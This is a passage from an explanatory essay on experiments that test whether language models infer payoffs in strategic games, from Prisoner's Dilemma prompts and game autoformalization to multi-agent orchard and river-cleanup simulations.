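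and defecting is worth 1, so the model should cooperate if s is above 50%. If mutual cooperation were worth 5 points instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 20%. Philosophers disagree about whether this is sound reasoning, because the model's choice doesn't cause the other player's. GPT-5.4 mini rejected it and defected even at 100% similarity. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or by 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and it made no qualitative difference to the models' choices.

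The researchers then removed the numbers and told five of the models only which outcomes each player preferred. This ranking is enough to show that defecting is dominant, but not to calculate a threshold. The models still behaved much as before, but they cooperated less at the similarity levels where they had previously switched from defecting to cooperating.

The models' written reasoning shows that this happened because they replaced the ranking with numbers of their own, usually the standard payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that recognises a famous game can fill in its usual payoffs, which works as long as the real payoffs are similar. If mutual cooperation were worth 5 points, a model that assumed 2 would cooperate too rarely, and checking its arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

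This is only a narrow test of incentive inference, since the prompt still ranks every outcome and contains no story to interpret. The researchers also took just ten samples per decision. But the result fits the view that goals explain much of the gap in GT-HarmBench, because newer models found the dominant action without the numbers when the goal stayed the same.

### Separating inference from goals

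None of these experiments fully separates a model's reading of the incentives from its goals. Researchers could do so by combining several controls.

Researchers can have the model write down its estimate of the payoffs, or at least of how each player ranks the outcomes. They can compare the estimate with the real payoffs and then check whether the model's choice follows from what it wrote.

| Does the estimate match the real payoffs? | Is the choice best for the player according to the estimate? | Likely explanation |
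|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model read the incentives and acted on them |
| Yes | No | It had another goal or made an error after reading them |
| No | Yes | It misread the incentives and then reasoned correctly |
| No | No | It misread them, and something else also affected its choice |

Without the written estimate, a researcher would count a lucky choice in either of the last two rows as a success.

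If the model estimates the payoffs before choosing, it adds numbers to the story, which may make the model more selfish. If it estimates them afterwards, it may adjust them to justify its choice. It is safest to ask for the estimate and the choice in separate conversations, and to repeat both often enough to see how much they vary.

A second control is to state the same goal whether or not the prompt includes payoff numbers. In the weapons scenario, one pair of prompts could ask for the action that best serves the minister's own interests, and another pair could ask for the best combined result for both countries. A model that understood the story should recommend accelerating for the first goal. For the second, it should recommend limits if it expects the rival to hold back. If Claude Opus 4.5 switched from limits to accelerating when the prompt asked for the minister's interests alone,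 that would show it had understood the incentives even when it preferred limits.

A model's apparent preferences can change with the task, even when no one adds or removes payoff numbers, so preferences measured in a separate task may not carry over to a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision errors from models' answers outside the games, then uses these estimates to predict the games' outcomes. In every game, every model earned more for itself than predicted. The play was consistent with almost no concern for the other player, although some partners also did well because the incentives happened to favour both players.

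Stating a goal isn't a complete solution either, as the Circle and Square experiment showed. The action names should therefore stay the same in every version. A researcher who suspects that the model treats a prompt with numbers as an exercise could also add irrelevant numbers to the story, such as a table of dates and budgets. If these made the model more selfish too, the payoffs could not be the reason.

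A third control uses games in which selfish and cooperative players should make the same choice. In the No Conflict games, one action is best for each player and for both together, so generosity is unlikely to explain a wrong answer. Every model scored at least 96% on the No Conflict stories, so hiding the numbers did not noticeably reduce accuracy in these games.

These games also showed that Llama 3.2 3B only seemed to understand the matrices. It had perfect Nash accuracy in the bare Prisoner's Dilemmas, but in the bare No Conflict games its accuracy dropped from 100% to zero. It also chose the safe option in nearly every bare Stag Hunt. The simplest explanation is that it always answered B, which was usually the label for defecting, for playing safe and for the worse action in No Conflict. When asked to classify the games, it was right 11% of the time, less than the 17% expected from guessing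 among six types. The other 13 models that played the bare matrices scored at least 96% in No Conflict, so a fixed preference for B can't explain why so many of them defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

However, 28 easy scenarios are a small sample, and a model could solve them by picking whichever action sounds more responsible. The green environmental scenarios have the same weakness. A harder version would make the friendly-sounding action the worse one. Suppose two dairy farms are deciding whether to share equipment, and the story mentions that an infection spreads between herds on shared machines. Each farm does better by refusing, whatever the other does, and both do best if neither shares, so a selfish farmer and a generous one should both refuse. If a model recommends sharing when the payoffs are hidden but not when they are shown, a change of goal can't easily explain the difference,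 and the model most likely failed to infer the incentives from the story.

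## Tests in which the model works out the payoffs itself

Some researchers test how a model understands a game's incentives by asking it to write down the game, including the payoffs, and then using ordinary software to find the equilibrium. Others place models in a simulated world where the models learn an action's payoff by trying it.

### From a description to a payoff matrix

Suppose a prompt tells a model that two bus companies run the same route at the same fare, and each must decide tonight whether to cut it. If only one company cuts, it takes most of the other's passengers, which is the worst outcome for the other company. In a fare war, where both cut, each company does worse than if neither had cut or if it alone had cut.

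Turning this into a game takes four steps:

1. List the players, here the two companies.
2. List the actions, which are holding the fare and cutting it.
3. Give each company a payoff for each of the four combinations.
4. Pass the matrix to a solver, a program that calculates the equilibria.

The third step is incentive inference. If we treat holding fares as cooperating and cutting them as defecting, the description implies that R and T are both higher than P, and that P is higher than S. It doesn't establish whether T is higher than R, because that depends on whether the extra passengers make up for the lower fare.

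Suppose each company carries 100 passengers a day at a fare of $3, and the cut lowers the fare to $2. A company that cuts its fare alone attracts 80 more passengers, but the description doesn't include whether it has seats for them.

| | Both hold (R) | Cut alone (T) | Both cut (P) | Hold alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has enough empty seats | $300 | $360 | $200 | $60 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
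| It must hire a bus for $100 | $300 | $260 | $200 | $60 | Stag Hunt |

Cutting is dominant if the company has enough seats, but if it has to hire a bus, holding is the best response to a rival that holds. The first case is a Prisoner's Dilemma and the second is a Stag Hunt. Both matrices fit the description, so a model that wrote down either one would have understood it. A researcher who expected the Prisoner's Dilemma and marked the Stag Hunt wrong would be testing whether the model shared an unstated assumption.

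### Writing the game as code

In *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models*, Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024) had GPT-4o translate descriptions of games into Prolog, a logic programming language. The prompt contained rules that apply to any game, followed by the Prisoner's Dilemma in words and in code as an example. GPT-4o then wrote the code for a new description. A Prolog solver checked whether the code was valid and returned any error messages, and GPT-4o had up to five attempts. Without the worked example, GPT-4o's code was unusable.

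Once the code is valid, a user can run the solver to find, for example, which moves would earn a player 100 points. But the solver can't check whether the payoffs fit the story, so the researchers did that by hand.

The test used 110 descriptions of five games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken (under the name Hawk-Dove), the Stag Hunt, Battle of the Sexes and matching pennies. Half of the descriptions gave the payoffs as numbers, so the model only had to copy them into the right places. The other half gave no numbers, so the model had to infer the payoffs from the story. GPT-4o correctly translated all ten standard stories, such as the one about two prisoners. It translated new stories correctly 90% of the time when they included numbers and 83% of the time when they didn't.

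These rates leave out five of the 100 new stories, which the researchers judged incomplete or ambiguous. GPT-4o also wrote most of the new stories, using one starting scenario per game as a template, and it may interpret its own descriptions more easily than those written by others.

People make mistakes in this step too. The paper's example of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for defecting alone, −10 for cooperating alone and 5 for mutual defection. The last number is presumably missing a minus sign, since the payoffs stand for years in prison. With the printed payoffs, defecting is still dominant, but mutual defection is the best outcome for both players, so there is no dilemma.

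The same team automated the check in *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios*. When a description gave exact payoffs, the software compared the model's payoffs with them. Otherwise, it checked only the order of the model's payoffs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, translated each description five times.

| | Correct, with numbers | Correct, without numbers | Correct among programs that ran, with numbers | Correct among programs that ran, without numbers |
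|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 67% | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 68% | 96% | 75% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates and leave out programs that failed while running, because those failures are coding problems. Most of the remaining errors are wrong payoffs, which were much more common when the model had to infer the payoffs.

Matching pennies accounts for a large part of the gap. Without numbers, Claude got it right 34% of the time and GPT-4o 30%. In the other four games, removing the numbers lowered the average by about 14 percentage points for Claude and 7 for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that the fault lies with some descriptions of matching pennies, which stated who wins without stating that the other player loses. However, a matrix that gave the winner 1 point and the other player 0 would satisfy the payoff order printed in the paper,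 so either the software applied a stricter rule or the models made some other mistake.

### Games with several moves

A payoff matrix suits games in which both players choose once, at the same time. For longer games, theorists draw a tree. Each branching point is a decision by one player or a chance event, and each path ends in a payoff for every player. If a player can't tell which of several points the game has reached, those points form an information set. The bus companies' game can also be drawn as a tree, with one company moving first and the other choosing without knowing that move. The second company's decision points then form an information set.

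In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) split the translation into two stages. The model first identifies the information sets and then writes code for the whole tree. If the code fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. Gambit, a standard program for game theory, can then calculate the equilibria.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 18 games, with five attempts at each. GPT-4o produced a correct tree at least once for all 18 games and on every attempt for 11 of them. GPT-4 produced a correct tree at least once for 15 games and on every attempt for 6. GPT-3.5 produced a correct tree for only one game, and not on every attempt. Without the first stage, GPT-4o solved only two of the 11 games in which players lacked information.

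Thirteen of the 18 descriptions contain numerical payoffs, so most of this test concerns the structure of the game. The five without them are Battle of the Sexes, Rock-Paper-Scissors, a nuclear crisis, a market entry game and a game in which one player may misread the other's move. GPT-4o was correct in 21 of 25 attempts at these five (84%) and 54 of 65 at the rest (83%), so the missing numbers did not noticeably lower its accuracy in this test.

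But the check was lenient when a description was vague, because Deng and colleagues accepted any tree consistent with it. This was reasonable, since one description can fit many games. In the market entry game, Firm 2 decides whether to enter Firm 1's market, and if it does, Firm 1 either fights or accommodates it. According to the description, Firm 1 earns more if Firm 2 stays out, the firms earn the same if Firm 1 accommodates, and Firm 2 earns more than Firm 1 if they fight.

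Suppose Firm 1 gets 5 if Firm 2 stays out, and each firm gets 2 if Firm 2 enters and Firm 1 accommodates. If a fight would leave Firm 1 with −1 and Firm 2 with 1, Firm 1 should accommodate. If it would leave Firm 1 with 3 and Firm 2 with 4, Firm 1 should fight. Both sets of payoffs fit the description. GPT-4o passed this game on all five attempts, but a pass doesn't show that it worked out what Firm 1 should do.

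The two-stage method also translated all 112 descriptions in Mensfelt and colleagues' collection, 102 on the first attempt and ten on the second. The 112 apparently include the five that Mensfelt and colleagues had set aside. A translation of an ambiguous description is more likely to pass when the scorer accepts every game consistent with the description. Deng and colleagues also stopped at the first correct answer, so someone had to recognise when an answer was correct.

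### A game tree for Romeo and Juliet

A play has no stated payoffs. Daskalakis, Gemp and colleagues (2024), in *Charting the Shapes of Stories with Game Theory*, used Google's Gemini to build a game tree for the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. They asked it for the main characters, the decisions those characters face, what else the characters could have done and how each would score each ending. They also asked for probabilities, and Gemini estimated, for example, a 30% chance that Juliet's message about her faked death would reach Romeo in time. The researchers chose the questions and assembled the answers, so the tree reflects their judgement as well as the model's.

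The paper builds two game trees and solves them with Gambit. In the equilibrium of the first, Juliet fakes her death and Romeo chooses to live, although he doesn't know whether she is dead. The second tree adds a chance that grief overwhelms Juliet and she kills herself. In its equilibrium, Juliet either marries Paris or fakes her death, with equal probability, and Romeo kills himself if the message fails to arrive.

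Only the second equilibrium includes what happens in the play. Daskalakis and colleagues say that this tree "rationalizes" the story. They call the task "highly ambiguous" and consider the ambiguity desirable, because readers also disagree about Juliet's motives.

That is sensible for literary analysis, but it would be a poor test of whether a model can infer incentives. Anyone free to choose the payoffs and add chance events could make almost any plot an equilibrium, most simply by giving each character a high payoff for doing what they did. The game tree would then match the plot whether or not the model had understood the characters.

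### Deciding which payoffs count as right

One remedy is to score only the order of the outcomes, as the automated check did for descriptions without numbers. A model then doesn't lose marks for writing 4, 3, 2 and 1 where the researcher had 5, 3, 1 and 0.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) ranks the outcomes in its prompt without giving numbers, for a similar reason: to keep the results from depending on one particular set of payoffs. Two agents choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends once either attacks.

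In a Stag Hunt, however, the best choice can depend on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order, so scoring the order isn't enough. If the bus company has to pay $100 for the extra bus, it should hold its fare only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will hold. If the bus costs $150, the order of the outcomes is the same but the threshold falls to 61%. A company that is 70% sure should therefore cut its fare in the first case and hold it in the second. Scoring the order also doesn't help when the description leaves the order open, as the original one did.

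Another remedy is to have several people classify each description and keep those on which they agree, as Cobben and colleagues did with a sample of their scenarios. Disagreement is a useful sign that a description is missing something, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is complete, because people can share an assumption. For example, economics students might all classify the bus companies' situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma because price competition is a common textbook example of one. It would be fairer to accept every order of payoffs that the description allows and give extra credit to a model that asks about the empty seats.

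The third remedy is to start from a working game, so that software determines the payoff of every outcome. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five randomly played games. The model had to write a runnable copy of the game in Python, including a reward function. Automatic tests compared the copy's rewards, legal moves and next positions with those in the records, and the model revised its code when a test failed.

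Lehrach and colleagues used ten games, four of them newly invented, and tested the copies of these games on fresh plays. The copies of games without hidden information were highly accurate. Four of the five copies of games with hidden information passed at least 98% of the tests, but the copy of gin rummy passed only about 75%. They think the main difficulty was calculating the payoffs, even with the scoring rules written out, because gin rummy's scoring has several stages.

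*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) concludes that accuracy on random plays doesn't guarantee that a copy is good enough to play from. Random players may never reach the positions in which a rare rule decides the game. In their final tests, Lehrach and colleagues reduced this risk by including players that searched ahead in the real game.

### Learning the payoffs by acting

A model can also learn payoffs from their consequences, with no description to translate. The easiest version gives the model a short list of candidates. Sobotka and colleagues did this with the two types of opponent. In the version of Kang's theory with unknown payoffs, each player has a finite list of matrices that might describe its own payoffs. The player picks one at random, with probability proportional to how well the matrix fits its experience so far, and plans as if that matrix were correct.

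In October 2026, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in two simulated worlds where the list of payoffs is far too long to go through. Each world has five agents, who see only the area around them and can't talk to one another. The hidden rules stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps each, and the agents can carry written lessons from one trial to the next.

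In OpenHarvest, the agents eat apples in an orchard. Apples come in up to five colours and go from unripe to ripe to overripe. For each colour, one stage pays 1 point, another 0.5 and the third 0.25, in an order that the agents must discover. How quickly an apple grows back also depends on the stage at which an agent ate it, according to a second hidden order. Each of the two orders has six possibilities, so there are 36 combinations per colour and 36⁵, or about 60 million, for all five.

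The prompt does explain the social side of the problem in words. An eaten apple grows back only if others are still hanging nearby, and each agent's score counts only its own points. Here are the results for five of the models, each playing in a team of copies:

| | Payoffs known by the end | Apples eaten at the best stage | Points per apple | Average points per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
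| GPT-6 Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 |

An agent that ate equally often at all three stages would average (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.58 points per apple. DeepSeek, which ran without written reasoning, scored barely higher, although it had worked out as many of the payoffs as Claude had.

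Once an agent in this test has discovered a payoff, that payoff is close to a stated one. After an agent eats a red unripe apple, the software adds the number of points the apple gave to every later prompt. The agents therefore have to find the payoffs, but they don't have to remember them or infer them from indirect evidence. If DeepSeek's low score is a failure at all, it is mainly a failure to act on numbers in its prompt.

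Eating an apple early may not be a mistake, because waiting is risky. If an apple is worth 0.5 now and 1 later, waiting is better only if the agent has more than an even chance of still getting it. Agents surrounded by greedy copies of themselves may be right to eat early, and Claude's agents may have waited partly because their partners did.

Guo and colleagues also put five different models in the same orchard, which helps distinguish these explanations. Claude still picked apples at their most valuable stage, so it could use what it knew without patient partners. But it stopped leaving apples to help the orchard regrow, and its score fell to the level of the other models. It wrote in one note, "Apples held back mostly go to others". No team in either arrangement kept the orchard alive for a full trial.

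In the other world, OpenCleanup, apples grow only while a shared river is fairly clean. Cleaning it requires picking up two tools in the right order, and only seven of the 16 possible pairs do anything. The models learned this part well. Most teams needed about 60 to 70 steps to clean their first patch of river in the first trial, but usually only 10 to 25 in later trials.

The simulator sets the reward for an apple, but the payoff for being a cooperative agent depends on how everyone behaves. Guo and colleagues estimated that payoff by running teams of GPT-6 Luna agents in which between zero and five were told to care about the whole group and the rest only about their own score. In OpenHarvest, selfish agents always earned more than cooperative ones facing the same partners, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

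OpenCleanup was more like Chicken. An agent did better by being selfish if the other four were cooperative, but a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in an entirely selfish team, because someone has to clean the river. These estimates come from one model and three sets of hidden rules per team, and a model that cleaned more efficiently might have produced different ones.

Over the five trials, fewer agents did the cleaning in nearly every team. With Claude and Gemma 4 31B, the total amount of cleaning stayed high, so the agents seem to have divided up the work. Both GPT-6 models cleaned less and earned less in later trials. In one trial, a GPT-6 Luna agent ate 39 apples without going near the river, while another copy of the model cleaned 49 patches and ate none. Scoring by the team's total would penalise the first agent for leaving the cleaning to others, although both agents were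 told in the prompt that only their own apples counted.
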